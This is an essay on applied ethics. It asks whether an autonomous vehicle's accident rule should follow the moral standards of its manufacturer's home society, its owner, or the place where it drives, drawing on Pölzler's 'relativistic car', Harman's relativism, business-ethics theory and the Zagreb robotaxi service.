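# Whose moral standards should govern an autonomous vehicle: the manufacturer's, the owner's, or those of the place where it drives

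## The problem and its terms

An autonomous vehicle is a car in which software, rather than a human driver, steers, brakes and accelerates. Engineers write and train that software long before any particular crash, so they decide in advance, deliberately or not, part of what the car will do when harm to someone is unavoidable. In the usual illustration, a self-driving car's brakes fail as it approaches a pedestrian crossing. It will kill a boy crossing against the signal if it stays on course, or an adult crossing with the signal if it swerves. Pölzler (2021), in *The Relativistic Car*, takes this case from the Moral Machine study, an online survey that put such crashes to millions of people around the world, and asks which death the car's programming ought to produce.

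People who would decide by the traffic signal will want the car to hold its course, since the adult followed the rules, while people who think the young come first will want it to swerve. When everyone involved lives in one country, that country can deal with the disagreement in its usual ways, through argument, legislation and the courts. But cars cross borders, and so do the people who build, own and ride in them and the pedestrians they might hit.

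### One crossing, four countries

A firm in country A designs a car, and a citizen of country B owns it. The car is driving in country C when its brakes fail. If it holds its course, it will kill a boy from C who is crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill an adult visitor from country D who is obeying the signal. Suppose, for illustration, that most people in A and D think the signal should decide, while most people in B and C think the car should spare the younger person. Holding course follows the standard of A and D, but kills a child in a country where most people reject that standard. Swerving follows the standard of B and C, but kills a visitor from a country where most people think obeying the signal should be enough to be spared.

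The car's *accident rule* is the part of its design that determines how it distributes harm or risk when no available manoeuvre avoids all harm. The rule need not be written down. A car whose software only ever brakes in its own lane still has one, because if its brakes fail it will hit whoever is in front of it, here the boy. The rule also covers choices where death isn't certain, such as how much room the car leaves a cyclist on one side when a lorry is coming on the other.

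The *home society* is the society where the manufacturer is based and designs the car's behaviour, which is A in the example. The *operating society* is the society where the car is driving at the time, which is C.

### The robotaxis of Zagreb

Arrangements much like this already exist. A robotaxi service has carried paying passengers in Zagreb, Croatia, since April 2026. The companies behind it come from three countries, as Investor.bg's *Pony AI и Uber пускат роботаксита в Хърватия* reported before the launch. The car is the Arcfox Alpha T5, an electric SUV from the Chinese state-owned group BAIC. Pony.ai, also Chinese, supplies the driving system. The Croatian start-up Verne owns and runs the fleet. The American company Uber offers the rides in its app and has agreed to invest in Verne.

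Press coverage is a little unclear about whether Verne's robotaxis in Croatia still carry a human operator. Popa (2026), in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*, reported in September that passenger rides had begun with nobody in the driver's seat, on a 22-kilometre route between Verne's headquarters, a business district and the airport, and that passengers booked them through Uber. Playtech's *Taxiurile fără șofer circulă deja într-o capitală apropiată de România*, which relays a Euronews reporter's visit, reports that the paid rides still have a safety operator on board and that the rides without one are tests with invited passengers. Popa does not make this distinction. Another report from the autumn, Lider's *Rimčev Verne najavljuje vožnje bez vozača, spreman vratiti novac EU-a*, fits Playtech's account better. It reports that the service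 had completed more than 5,000 rides since April, that the driverless part was in a test phase, and that Verne planned to open it to the public in 2027 with 30 cars.

*Stižu nova pravila za robotaksije u Zagrebu!* (Večernji.hr) reports that robotaxi services need the local authority's approval under Croatian road transport law, and that the authority must first regulate how the vehicles may use its streets. On 3 December, Antunović (2026) reported in *Tomašević priprema grad za Rimčeve robotaksije, otvara im gotovo sve ulice!* that Zagreb was preparing to change its existing decision, that commercial rides without an operator cannot start until it does, and that the city does not propose limiting the vehicles to particular roads or districts.

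In Zagreb, the manufacturer's country (A) is China, and the country where the car drives (C) is Croatia. The owner's country (B) is also Croatia, because Verne owns the car, so the real case is a bit simpler than the invented one. The passengers complicate it again, because a service that runs to an international airport will carry people from anywhere, and the pedestrians on the crossings will come from anywhere too. In June, Avvenire's *L’auto senza guidatore tra etica e algoritmi* (2026) had already discussed the Zagreb launch alongside the question of whether a car should protect its passengers or pedestrians, and warned that any answer in code will conflict with very different cultural sensibilities.

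"The manufacturer" can mean more than one company. BAIC builds the Zagreb car, but Pony.ai's system makes the driving decisions, so an accident rule, if anyone has deliberately designed one, is more likely to be Pony.ai's work than BAIC's. Verne also has a part in it, since it chose the system and puts the cars on the road. BAIC and Pony.ai happen to share a home society, but a carmaker and its software supplier can come from different ones. Uber and another Chinese software firm, Momenta, started a robotaxi pilot in Munich in November, with a safety attendant in each car. Kurir's *Taksi bez vozača na ulicama ovog evropskog grada* reports Momenta's claim that its driver-assistance software runs in more than 1.4 million production cars, from makers that include Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volkswagen. Engineers in China may therefore have designed part of a German-branded car's behaviour.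 When the brand and the software come from different societies, the society that matters for the accident rule is the one where engineers design the car's behaviour.

Lider reports that Filip Cindrić, Verne's director of operations, told reporters the system is calibrated for Zagreb traffic through mapping and data collection, down to every sign, pedestrian crossing, cycle path and tram track. Adapting a car to a city in this way gives its software an accurate picture of the crossing, but does not determine what the car should do about the two people on it.

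### Universalism, relativism and plain disagreement

One reply to the dispute between A and C is that one of them is wrong. *Moral universalism* is the view that one true morality applies to everyone, whatever they or their society believe. If that morality favours the adult who has the signal, it favours him in C as much as in A, and the majority in C is mistaken. Universalists can disagree about what the true morality is. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, and a deontologist, who starts from duties and rights, can both be universalists and disagree about the boy. Pölzler observes that almost everyone who writes about the ethics of self-driving car accidents has assumed universalism, mostly without saying so.

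*Moral relativism* is the view that the truth of a moral judgement depends on the standards of some person or group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, last revised June 2026) gives the example of polygamy. The judgement that polygamy is wrong may be true relative to one society and false relative to another, and there is no further fact about whether it is simply true. Some philosophers keep the word "relativism" for groups and call the version about individuals "subjectivism". The distinction will matter for owners, whose personal convictions may differ from those of the society they come from. Pölzler uses a simple group version, in which the relevant standards are the moral beliefs of people in a whole society or culture, not their traditions, practices or feelings.

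Moral disagreement between societies does not by itself show that each society is right by its own standards. The claim that societies disagree is empirical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a strong form of it descriptive moral relativism, the view that moral disagreements across societies are deep and widespread, and much more significant than whatever agreement there is. A universalist can accept all of that and conclude that a great many people are wrong. Relativism about moral truth requires a further premise, usually that it is implausible that reasoning could always resolve fundamental disagreements. Universalists deny either that premise or that relativism follows from it.

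Relativism could be true even if every society agreed about the boy, but it would then make little practical difference to the car. In Pölzler's example, one culture believes that an act is right and another believes that it is wrong. The relativist has to say that it is right for the first and wrong for the second, while the universalist has to give both the same answer. The two views necessarily differ over what a car should do only where beliefs diverge. So a survey of moral opinion can't show whether relativism is true, but it can show how much the question matters in practice.

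Tolerance is a third, separate idea. Someone in A may consistently hold that C is wrong about the boy and that A has no business imposing its view on C's streets. That person is a tolerant universalist. Relativism does not entail tolerance, though many people think it does; according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers believe they are mistaken. "Do not interfere with other societies" is itself a moral judgement, and a relativist has to say by whose standards it is true.

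### Who acts and who judges

A relativist still has to say whose standards count. The *appraiser* is the person or group that makes a moral judgement, and the *agent* is the person or group whose conduct is judged. When a resident of C condemns the engineers in A, the resident is the appraiser and the engineers are the agents. Under *agent relativism*, an act is judged by the agent's standards. Under *appraiser relativism*, the more common position, a judgement is true or false by the appraiser's standards.

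Agent relativism is hard to apply at the crossing because it is unclear who the agent is. The car has no moral beliefs. The engineers may be the agents because they designed the accident rule, in which case A's standards apply and the car ought to hold its course. Or the owner may be the agent because he or she sent the car onto the road, in which case B's standards apply and it ought to swerve. There are more candidates in Zagreb. The passenger there starts the car by closing the doors, fastening the seat belt and pressing a button, and on the driverless rides a remote team monitors the vehicle without steering it, as Playtech describes. None of these people chooses between the boy and the adult in any ordinary sense, and agent relativism doesn't help to pick one of them, because it only determines whose standards apply once the agent has been identified. C's standards apply if somebody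 from C counts as acting, as the authority that allowed the car onto the road might.

Under appraiser relativism, a moral judgment is true or false relative to the standards of whoever is judging. If a resident of C says that the car ought to swerve and an engineer in A says that it ought to hold its course, both judgments are true by the standards of the speaker's own society. If the car does swerve, the visitor's family in D can say, truly by D's standards, that it should not have. The car cannot follow all these judgments, so a designer who starts from appraiser relativism needs an additional reason for letting one set of appraisers decide. Pölzler lets the society where the car operates decide, arguing that the programming affects its people most.

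Gilbert Harman, a prominent defender of relativism, argues that telling a person "you ought to do this" implies that the person has reasons that can move him to do it, and that people are likely to have such reasons only if they have implicitly agreed with others about how to behave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this combines the agent's standpoint with the appraiser's, since Harman assumes that both are parties to the agreement. On that view, a pedestrian in C could address this kind of "ought" to an engineer in A only if they shared such an agreement, and it is not obvious that exporting a car to a country creates one.

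### The four answers

One option is to base the accident rule on the moral standards of the manufacturer's home society, A. The car would then follow A's view wherever it drives, so it would hold its course at the crossing in C.

The car could also follow the moral standards of its owner, or of its passenger if it is a taxi. A car whose owner comes from B and shares the majority view there would then swerve, while an identical car on the same street would stay on course if its owner came from A and agreed with most people there.

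A third candidate is the society where the car operates. Under its standards, the car swerves in C no matter who built or owns it, and changes its behaviour when it crosses into A. Pölzler calls this a *relativistic car*.

Finally, a single standard could apply everywhere, with an authority that comes from something other than the majority opinion of any one society. How the car acts on the crossing would then depend on that standard, which we can't work out from the opinions of A, B, C and D.

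A car that follows A's standard in every country behaves just as uniformly as a car built to a universal standard, and an observer could not tell them apart, but the justifications differ. If opinion in A shifted towards sparing the young, only a manufacturer that defers to its home society, A, would have to rewrite the accident rule for every country it sells to.

A view about moral truth is also not enough to determine the answer. A universalist can think C is mistaken and still want C to decide, out of tolerance or because they believe people should govern their own roads. An agent relativist will choose A or B depending on who counts as acting. The visitor from D dies if the car swerves, but none of the four answers gives D's opinion any control over the car.

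## The case for the society where the car operates

Thomas Pölzler, a philosopher at the University of Graz, derives the idea of a relativistic car by assuming that moral relativism is true and that a designer wants only to build an ethical car. He explores the idea without endorsing it. His stated aim was to give it a first explicit discussion, and he thinks the evidence leaves open whether morality is universal or relative. He also raises many of the objections himself.

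### From local beliefs to a local accident rule

He works with a version of relativism on which an act is right for a society if most of its members believe it is right. The designer therefore has to find out what most people in C believe to know whether the car ought to swerve there. No utilitarian or deontological argument could show they are wrong, because on this view their belief makes the answer true. If most people in A believe the opposite, the right accident rule for A is the opposite one, and a car that drives in both countries has to change its rule at the border.

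Pölzler prefers the view of the crossing held in society C, where the car operates, to the view held in society A, because the programming determines whether boys and adults in C, not A, live or die. This is a claim about whose judgement should decide, and someone could accept or reject it regardless of their view of moral truth.

The argument rules out letting each owner choose the accident rule, since on this view one person's belief does not make anything right. It also gives no authority to customs people no longer believe in. If C has a tradition of deference to the old, but most people there now think a car should spare the young, the relativistic car spares the young.

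All of this depends on relativism, and Pölzler offers two arguments for taking it seriously. One is based on how much cultures disagree about morality. If a single morality applied to everyone, whole cultures would have to be badly mistaken, and he finds it more plausible that each culture has its own moral truth. He acknowledges gaps in this argument. Some of the disagreement might be about facts. For instance, two countries could disagree about the boy only because one expects more people to ignore the signal if cars spare those who do. Bias or irrationality might also explain how so many people could be wrong about morality. And disagreement is compatible with nihilism, the view that there are no moral truths.

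His other argument appeals to what ordinary people think morality is. In a study he ran with a colleague, many more participants thought both sides of a moral disagreement can be right than thought only one side or neither can. He argues that an analysis of moral concepts should respect such intuitions. This argument seems weaker, because a survey can show what people mean by "wrong", but people can share a mistaken view of morality.

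Even if relativism is true, Pölzler doesn't think it immediately follows that anyone ought to build the car, because moral reasons do not always outweigh other reasons and nobody has a duty to build something infeasible. Since nobody can be certain of relativism, he also gives considerable weight to the practical effects of an accident rule. Those effects should interest universalists too. An official in C who thinks her country's majority is wrong about the boy might still want cars to follow the majority's view if that brought safer cars onto the road sooner.

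### A car on the Russian–Chinese border

*Finding differences in perspectives between designers and engineers*, a 2023 paper on trustworthy AI for autonomous cars, repeats an earlier author's question about whether a self-driving car should change its behaviour when someone takes it to a country with different cultural perceptions. Pölzler works out the relativist's answer for the border between Russia and China. The Moral Machine researchers grouped countries with similar responses, and Russia fell into the Western cluster and China into the Eastern one, where respondents gave less weight to sparing younger people over older ones. If these results are accurate, a car that follows relativism should give less weight to sparing younger people when it crosses from Russia into China, and more when it crosses the other way.

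Changing a weight does not always change who dies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car swerves to save the boy if it gives more weight to youth than to obeying the signal. Obeying the signal has a weight of 5 in both countries, and youth has a weight of 8 in Russia. If youth has a weight of 6 in China, the car swerves in both countries, but if it has a weight of 4, the car swerves only in Russia. So the designer has to know how much each population cares about youth compared with everything else at stake in the crash, not just that Chinese respondents care less about youth than Russian ones do.

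The car uses the setting of the place where it is driving, even for visitors, so it gives a Russian tourist at a crossing in China the weight set by Chinese standards. How often a car would have to change its setting depends on what counts as a society. If each of the Moral Machine's clusters counts as one, two settings for the weight given to youth would be enough for the whole world, but if Bavaria counts as a society of its own, the car may need hundreds.

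### Would people accept such cars sooner?

Pölzler's first practical argument is that cars which follow local moral opinion would be adopted sooner. Human error causes most road accidents, and he expects self-driving cars to prevent tens of thousands of deaths and hundreds of thousands of injuries a year. Delay would therefore mean more deaths, so an accident rule that speeds up the cars' introduction is, other things being equal, better than one that slows it down. He predicts that people will be more willing to buy the cars, approve of others buying them and support favourable laws if the cars do what those people believe is right. The relativistic car matches majority opinion everywhere by definition, whereas a universal rule will contradict it somewhere. *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019) quotes Edmond Awad, who led the Moral Machine study, as saying similarly that ethicists'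 work on these dilemmas would be useless if citizens disagreed with their solution.

The prediction assumes that people buy what they approve of. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, gave a reason to doubt this. A car that sacrifices its passenger to save several pedestrians may do what most people think is right and still put off buyers who believe their own safety should come first. Klampfer, in *Ethical and Political Dilemmas of Programming Autonomous Vehicles*, likewise describes people as wanting others to ride in cars that minimise harm, but preferring for themselves a car that protects its passengers. The relativistic car follows people's moral beliefs, not their buying preferences, so where people are split in this way, they would approve of it but not buy it. Pölzler notes that people prefer to be saved themselves, and expects the effect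 of matching beliefs to be even stronger where a driver's own safety is at stake. That is plausible where morality and self-interest agree, but where they conflict, matching people's moral beliefs could slow adoption.

This problem is smaller at the crossing, where both possible victims are outside the car. It is also smaller for a robotaxi company such as Verne, which buys cars for other people to ride in. Its passengers can still refuse to get in, however.

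One survey directly links relativism to acceptance of self-driving cars. In *Self-driving Car Acceptance and the Role of Ethics*, Karnouskos (2020) asked 126 people how far they agreed with 24 statements, on a five-point scale. Twenty statements expressed five ethical frameworks (utilitarianism, deontology, relativism, absolutism and pluralism), four for each. The other four measured acceptance, for example whether the respondent would buy a self-driving car over a normal one. The survey grew out of a master's thesis and was initially aimed at master's students, and almost 59% of respondents were under 30.

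Karnouskos then used structural equation modelling, which estimates how strongly attitudes are linked from the answers to several questions about each. Agreement with relativism was associated with acceptance, with a standardised coefficient of 0.244. This means that someone one standard deviation more relativist was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation more accepting, with the other frameworks held constant. But all five coefficients were positive and statistically significant. Pluralism, the view that some values are universal but cultures apply them differently, had the highest at 0.362, followed by utilitarianism at 0.350 and deontology at 0.265. Absolutism, the view that the same moral rules apply to everyone everywhere, had the lowest at 0.218, only slightly below relativism, which it contradicts. Karnouskos concludes that the results give no reason to prefer any one framework.

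The survey is very weak support for the adoption argument. It compared people with different attitudes, not cars with different accident rules, so it can't show that anyone would accept a car more readily because its rule matched local opinion. It also did not break the answers down by country or culture. People who tend to agree with any statement could produce positive links for all five frameworks at once. One of the four relativism statements was about following the owner's morals rather than society's.

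In the individual answers, 55% agreed that the car's decision will depend on the ethics of the society's culture, and 69% agreed that there are global moral rules that all cars should follow. So at least 24% agreed with both, which makes sense if they think the global rules leave room for local ones. They might be happy with how a car that follows local ethics drives at home, but object if it stopped following a global rule after crossing a border.

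Larger and more recent polls suggest that accident rules are not the main reason people hesitate to use self-driving cars. In 2026 the pollster YouGov asked people in eight countries how comfortable they would feel riding in one. According to Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, 43% in Singapore said very or fairly comfortable, against 39% in Poland, 31% in the United States and 20% in Britain. More than 60% of the British respondents expected driverless vehicles to have a negative effect on jobs. None of the reported questions was about accident rules, so the poll can't show that these rules don't matter to people. It does show that comfort varies widely between countries, and people who expect self-driving cars to put taxi drivers out of work would still worry about a car that followed local moral standards perfectly.

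A British survey that did include the subject had similar results. GB News' *Motorists back away from self-driving cars as 'very negative' views cause havoc* reports that 10% of respondents named ethical dilemmas in emergencies as a concern, nearly a quarter named safety, 18% technical failure and 17% the lack of human control. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found that 71% of adults would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one. Waymo and Tesla are American companies, so designing the cars in the United States has not been enough to reassure most Americans.

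Accident rules could still affect adoption. *Driving on autopilot*, an annotated version of the study by Bonnefon and his colleagues, argues that fatal dilemmas may be extremely rare and still have a disproportionate influence on decisions about the cars, because they are so emotionally striking. One widely reported death could make an accident rule important to people who had never thought about it. But public opinion might also adjust to the rule. Huang (2019), in *Law’s Halo and the Moral Machine*, presented people with a driverless car that sacrifices its passenger to save more people, and found evidence that the presence of the law can influence their moral intuitions. If this happens with accident rules generally, an unpopular rule may become less unpopular after a country adopts it. That would weaken the case for matching opinion at the start, and the beliefs a relativistic car is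 supposed to follow would be partly a product of the rules already in force.

### One rule on each road

Cars that follow different accident rules can make a crash worse. In Pölzler's example, there is a pile-up with a boy on one side of the road and an adult on the other. If some cars swerve towards the boy and others towards the adult, both may die, but at least one would survive if all the cars behaved the same way. Relativistic cars avoid this problem because every car in the territory follows the same majority belief.

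As Pölzler says, cars with a single universal rule are consistent too, so consistency is no reason to prefer local standards to universal ones. It is a reason to prefer them to the manufacturer's or the owner's. If every manufacturer followed the standards of its home society, Chinese, German and American cars on the same street in Zagreb could follow three different accident rules. If every owner chose, there could be many more.

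A shared moral belief is also not enough to make cars behave alike. Karnouskos points out that manufacturers will implement the same ethical framework differently, and that an expensive car may analyse more alternatives before a crash than a cheap one. Two cars that both give priority to the young could still choose different manoeuvres if only one recognised the child. Consistency would need a technical standard, which an authority could write for a territory whether or not its content came from majority opinion.

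### Less moral uncertainty, but more to find out

A manufacturer that wants to follow the universal moral truth has to choose between utilitarianism, deontology, contractualism and their many versions, and philosophers do not agree on which is correct. Pölzler argues that relativism removes most of this uncertainty because the manufacturer only has to find out what people in the society where the car operates believe, which is an empirical question.

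This holds only if relativism is true, and Pölzler says we don't know that it is. Suppose a designer thinks there is an even chance that it is. If it is, following the majority in C guarantees the right answer. Otherwise, the majority may be right or wrong about the boy, and the designer has no better idea which than before. The relativistic car is therefore another bet under moral uncertainty, although its instructions are easier to state than those of most moral theories.

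Manufacturers or governments would have to survey moral opinion repeatedly as it changed, and somebody could tamper with the results. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge who led a German commission on the ethics of self-driving cars, has worried that China might program cars to spare people with high scores in its social credit system. Pölzler also mentions that rich people might bribe officials or manufacturers to make the roads safer for themselves. Someone could corrupt a universal rule too, but he thinks the risk is greater with relativistic cars. Their rules change often, so an illegitimate change is easier to hide in a regular update, and a government can steer a survey by rewording the scenarios or choosing whom to ask. Publishing each change with the data behind it would help, but it would not stop a government that controls both the changes and the data.

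### Moral colonialism

Pölzler expected companies in countries such as the United States, Germany and Japan to set most accident rules. If their cars behaved identically everywhere, a small part of humanity would be imposing its moral views on the rest, which he calls moral colonialism. He credits the worry to Azim Shariff, one of the lead researchers on the Moral Machine. *A study on driverless-car ethics offers a troubling look into our values*, Lester's 2019 article for The New Yorker, quotes Shariff urging manufacturers to be "sensitive to the cultural differences" in the places where they introduce such ethical decisions.

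China is not on that list of countries, and Chinese software now drives the robotaxis in Zagreb. The objection applies whether or not the exporter is Western. A Croatian pedestrian has as much reason to object to a rule that merely reflects Chinese opinion as a Chinese pedestrian has to object to one that merely reflects German opinion.

Pölzler bases the objection on consequences rather than on a universal duty of tolerance, which a relativist could not easily claim. He says that most people in most societies oppose moral colonialism, so a car programmed with foreign moral standards could provoke public outrage, hostility towards the manufacturer or its home country, and a refusal to allow the cars at all. He also cites psychological studies suggesting that universalists tend to be less tolerant of people who disagree with them. If so, a universalist manufacturer is more likely to override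 local opinion, even though universalism does not require it to.

But a uniform rule is colonial only if some societies impose it on others. If A, B, C and D negotiated a common accident rule as equals, every car would behave the same way without any country dictating to the rest. A company in A, however, could survey the people of C and program the majority view into its cars without permission from anyone in C. It would still have decided, from abroad, whose opinions count and how to measure them. The colonialism objection is therefore a better argument for letting C's institutions choose the rule than for copying the opinions of C's majority. Those institutions might follow the majority or prefer a rule that other countries already use.

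It is also unclear how much of the resentment a local accident rule would remove. In an April 2026 Opinium poll in Britain, 41% agreed that the country should let only British and allied firms run driverless vehicles there. Their objection is to who runs the cars, so a company from a non-allied country could follow British moral opinion exactly and they would still object.

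## The case for the manufacturer's home society

A manufacturer's engineers have to write the rule a car follows in an accident, and they may believe they shouldn't build a car that does something wrong, wherever it drives. They may believe this even if applying their own country's moral views abroad makes the company look like a colonial power.

### The engineers as agents

An agent relativist has to decide who is acting at the crossing in C, and the manufacturer is the best candidate. The owner bought a car that already had an accident rule, and an official in C may have approved the car without knowing what it would do about the boy. The engineers in A had months to think about such cases and could have programmed the car to swerve or hold its course. If they share the majority view in A, the agent relativist should conclude that the car should hold its course.

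Gilbert Harman's moral relativism helps to explain why the engineers' own standards should count. In *What is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) argues that a moral demand applies to a person only if they accept it, meaning they intend to act on it, or would accept it if not for ignorance of the facts, incomplete reasoning or a non-moral defect such as confusion. He also assumes that people can accept different demands without any of them making such a mistake. In one of his examples, typical middle-class Americans accept a demand not to cause animals needless suffering, while the Hopi, as the philosopher Richard Brandt described them, did not accept so strong a demand. Harman doesn't attribute this to ignorance or irrationality.

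Most people in C accept a demand to put the young first. If the engineers in A would still reject it after learning everything relevant about C and thinking it through, then on this view the demand doesn't apply to them. A resident of C who says the engineers ought to have made the car swerve would be misusing moral language. C can still ban the car because, on Harman's account, legal demands apply to everyone in an area who meets certain conditions, whether or not they have a compelling reason to comply.

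The argument doesn't require A's standard to be correct for everyone. Harman says that a relativist can think an act would be wrong for her without thinking it would be wrong for anyone else in a similar situation. An engineer in A could therefore refuse to write the swerving rule and think no worse of an engineer in C who writes it.

The theory behind this is controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many would say that a moral judgement can apply to a person whether or not that person is motivated to follow it, and even some relativists reject the link to motivation. The link has the awkward consequence that the people running a car firm would be under no moral demand to protect pedestrians if they did not care about them and no ignorance or confusion explained their indifference.

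Harman's account, even if it is right, ties moral demands to the people who accept them, not to their country. He suspects that some professional criminals in the United States aren't subject to the demand not to kill, although most people there are. Similarly, an engineer in A who thinks cars should spare children isn't bound by a majority in A that disagrees. The argument therefore supports the designers' standards, and A's only as far as the designers share them.

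The standards of the manufacturer's home society, A, might also tell the engineers to defer to those of C, the place where the car drives. Harman points out that a driver ought to keep left in England and right in France, and that this alone isn't relativism, because both drivers may accept the same principle of using the side that law and custom designate. If people in A think accident rules are local conventions like these, their own morality requires the car to swerve in C. If they think swerving means killing an innocent man, their morality probably doesn't require it. A survey of people in A that covered only crossings in A wouldn't show which they believe.

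### Integrity

Suppose engineers in society A think it is wrong to kill someone who obeyed a traffic signal in order to save someone who ignored it, and a customer in society C asks for a car that does that. According to the integrity argument, the engineers should refuse, as they would at home, because they are just as responsible for building a car they export. The argument is most attractive when the request is vile, such as one for a car that spares men before women, but a universal limit would rule out that car anyway. The traffic-signal case is therefore a better test of what integrity adds.

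A lot depends on how strongly the engineers object. If they think the signal is a slightly better basis for the rule but that reasonable people can disagree, building the other car is a bit like an architect designing a house in a style she dislikes. Asking them to build it is a much greater demand if they think the car would be doing something close to murder.

Integrity also doesn't require every car to behave the same way. *The Fit Between Integrity and Integrative Social Contracts Theory* treats consistency as one aspect of integrity, along with wholeness and authenticity. A firm could sell cars that swerve in C and hold their course in A and still be consistent, if it followed the principle that the people who share a road should choose its accident rule. The firm would be inconsistent if it told people in A that swerving is wrong everywhere and then sold swerving cars in C.

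The argument's main limitation is that it justifies only a refusal to build. Engineers who can't in good conscience build a car that swerves can decline to sell in C, but their conscience doesn't entitle them to send C a car that holds its course. If they decline and no other firm supplies C, human drivers will go on causing crashes there that self-driving cars might have prevented.

### Home and host countries in business ethics

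Business ethicists were arguing about whether to follow home-country or host-country standards long before companies sold rides in self-driving cars. In *Values in Tension*, Donaldson (1996) asks what managers should do when they encounter practices abroad that seem unethical. They could follow local practice or apply their home standards everywhere. He thinks the answer lies between the two, since some activities are wrong everywhere. In another paper, Donaldson considers host-country standards on pollution, discrimination and pay that look too low from the home country, and asks whether a manager who applies home standards instead is failing to respect the host country.

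Donaldson distinguishes two reasons why home and host norms may conflict, as *Inverting Donaldson's Framework* (2015) explains. The societies may be at different stages of economic development, or their cultures may differ. If C accepts cars with shorter-range sensors because it can't afford better ones, engineers in A could build them with a clear conscience, provided they would accept the same sensors in A if A were as poor. The disagreement about the boy looks cultural, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to disappear if C gets richer.

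Donaldson later developed a more general theory, integrative social contracts theory, with Thomas Dunfee. *Precis for Ties that Bind* (Donaldson and Dunfee, 2000) describes it as combining two kinds of contract. The first consists of the often unspoken understandings within industries, companies and economic systems, which make them moral communities. The second is a deeper, universal contract that takes precedence over the first.

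The universal contract is a thought experiment about which terms people everywhere would accept for doing business with each other. Donaldson and Dunfee think people would leave each economic community *moral free space*, or room to create its own ethical norms. A norm counts as authentic if most members follow it and members are free to speak up about it and to leave the community. But people would also insist on *hypernorms*, principles so fundamental that they override any conflicting local norm. Puffer and McCarthy's *Business Ethics in a Transforming Economy* gives core human rights, respect for human dignity and good citizenship as examples.

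So a car maker would have to check that most people in C hold the norm about sparing the young, and then that the norm violates no hypernorm. Both checks are needed because Donaldson and Dunfee reject cultural relativism and hold that an authentic norm can still be unacceptable, as *Can Hypernorms be Justified?* points out. Someone might argue that killing a man because he is older violates human dignity. If that is right, C's norm fails and the car shouldn't follow it. But it is hard to be sure, because the theory has no settled list of hypernorms. Managers are expected to look for principles on which religions, philosophies and cultures converge.

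### The six priority rules at the crossing

If both norms pass, the theory offers six rules for deciding which has priority. Puffer and McCarthy, who applied them to Russian business in the 1990s, say the six must be used together, without ranking any above the others in advance.

Under Rule 1, the host community's norms govern a transaction that takes place entirely within that community and has no significant adverse effects on anyone else. This would favour C if the carmaker, the owner and both pedestrians were all from C. But the car comes from A, its owner comes from B, and swerving kills a visitor from D.

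Rule 2 is to use any existing norm for settling such conflicts, again provided that doing so has no significant adverse effects on others. Human drivers have such a norm, since visitors are expected to follow the local rules of the road. This favours C's standard, but following it kills the visitor. If his death is enough to set rule 2 aside, the rule will be of little use in fatal crashes.

Rule 3 gives priority to the norm of the more extensive or more global community. Puffer and McCarthy use it to put the norms of Russian business in general above those of the mafia, which is a much smaller community. At the crossing there are two countries on each side. If we counted people instead, a Chinese standard would override a Croatian one in Zagreb just because China has more people, and it's hard to see why anyone in Zagreb should accept that.

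Rule 4 favours norms that are essential to the economic environment over norms that could damage it. Traffic depends on people obeying signals, and a car that spares pedestrians who ignore them might weaken that habit. This supports A's norm, but only slightly, because brake failures are so rare that few pedestrians would consider them.

Rule 5 is to look for patterns of consistency among norms. Puffer and McCarthy note, for example, that norms against extortion are consistent with norms against murder and money laundering. This doesn't help much at the crossing, because deciding by the signal fits the rules on right of way, and sparing the boy fits low speed limits near schools.

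Rule 6 is to prefer well-defined norms to vaguer ones. This also favours A's norm, because a signal is red or green, whereas a car that spares the young has to estimate people's ages, and someone has to decide how large an age difference matters.

Rules 4 and 6 therefore support holding course, rule 2 supports swerving if it applies at all, and the others don't settle the matter. A manager would still have to use judgement. More importantly for the manufacturer's case, rules 4 and 6 favour the signal, not the society where the engineers work. If A and C swapped opinions, the same two rules would support C. None of the six depends on where a product was designed, while rule 1 explicitly favours the host. The theory lets a firm from A reject a local norm that violates a hypernorm, but it doesn't give the firm general permission to apply A's standards abroad.

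### One design to test and answer for

There is also a practical case for using one accident rule everywhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manufacturer tests each accident rule in 10,000 simulated crashes and sells cars in 30 countries. Giving each country its own rule would require 300,000 simulations instead of 10,000, plus tests of what happens when a car changes rules at a border. Even if the simulations take little computing, engineers have to investigate the surprising results, and do so again when the software changes. A single rule also lets the firm learn more from each real crash, since a death in one country may reveal a fault in the rule its cars use in all the others.

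The savings are smaller if countries fall into a few groups with similar views, as the Moral Machine researchers suggested. They also don't favor A's rule in particular, because a firm that used C's rule everywhere, or one negotiated between countries, would have just as little to test. A's only advantage is that the engineers already know the place and can test there first.

A single rule may make it easier to establish who is responsible for a death. Dignum (2017) argues in *Responsible Autonomy* that people should be able to explain an AI system's decision from its algorithms and data, and that a clear chain of responsibility should link the decision to the user, owner, manufacturer and developer. If the manufacturer uses one rule everywhere, it can't blame a local office or a polling company for choosing the wrong setting.

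However, Dignum also wants such systems to represent the moral values and social norms of the context they operate in, which for a car driving in C would naturally be C's. The boy's parents could also find out exactly who chose the rule and why, but the answer may still be a bad one, since the reason would be that most people in A prefer the rule.

### How home standards enter without a decision

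A manufacturer's cars can carry its home society's standards abroad even if the manufacturer never deliberately chose them. Dignum starts from the premise that design is never value-free, and says that even simple software tools incorporate their engineers' values.

One route is training data. A system that learns by imitating drivers in A will learn how much room they leave cyclists and how soon they slow down for someone standing at the kerb. Another route is test scenarios. If pedestrians in A rarely cross against the signal, the engineers may write few tests of such crossings, and faults in how the car handles them are more likely to go unnoticed. The boy in C could then be at greater risk even though nobody decided that his life should count for less.

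Standards can also enter through the weights a driving system uses to compare possible paths. Suppose the car that has to pass between a cyclist and a lorry has two options, with made-up risks of serious injury per ten million passes. If it stays closer to the lorry, the risk is 1 for the cyclist and 3 for the passenger. If it moves closer to the cyclist, the risk is 4 for the cyclist and 1 for the passenger. With equal weights, the totals are 4 and 5, so the car stays closer to the lorry. If an injury to the passenger counts double, the totals are 7 and 6, so the car moves closer to the cyclist.

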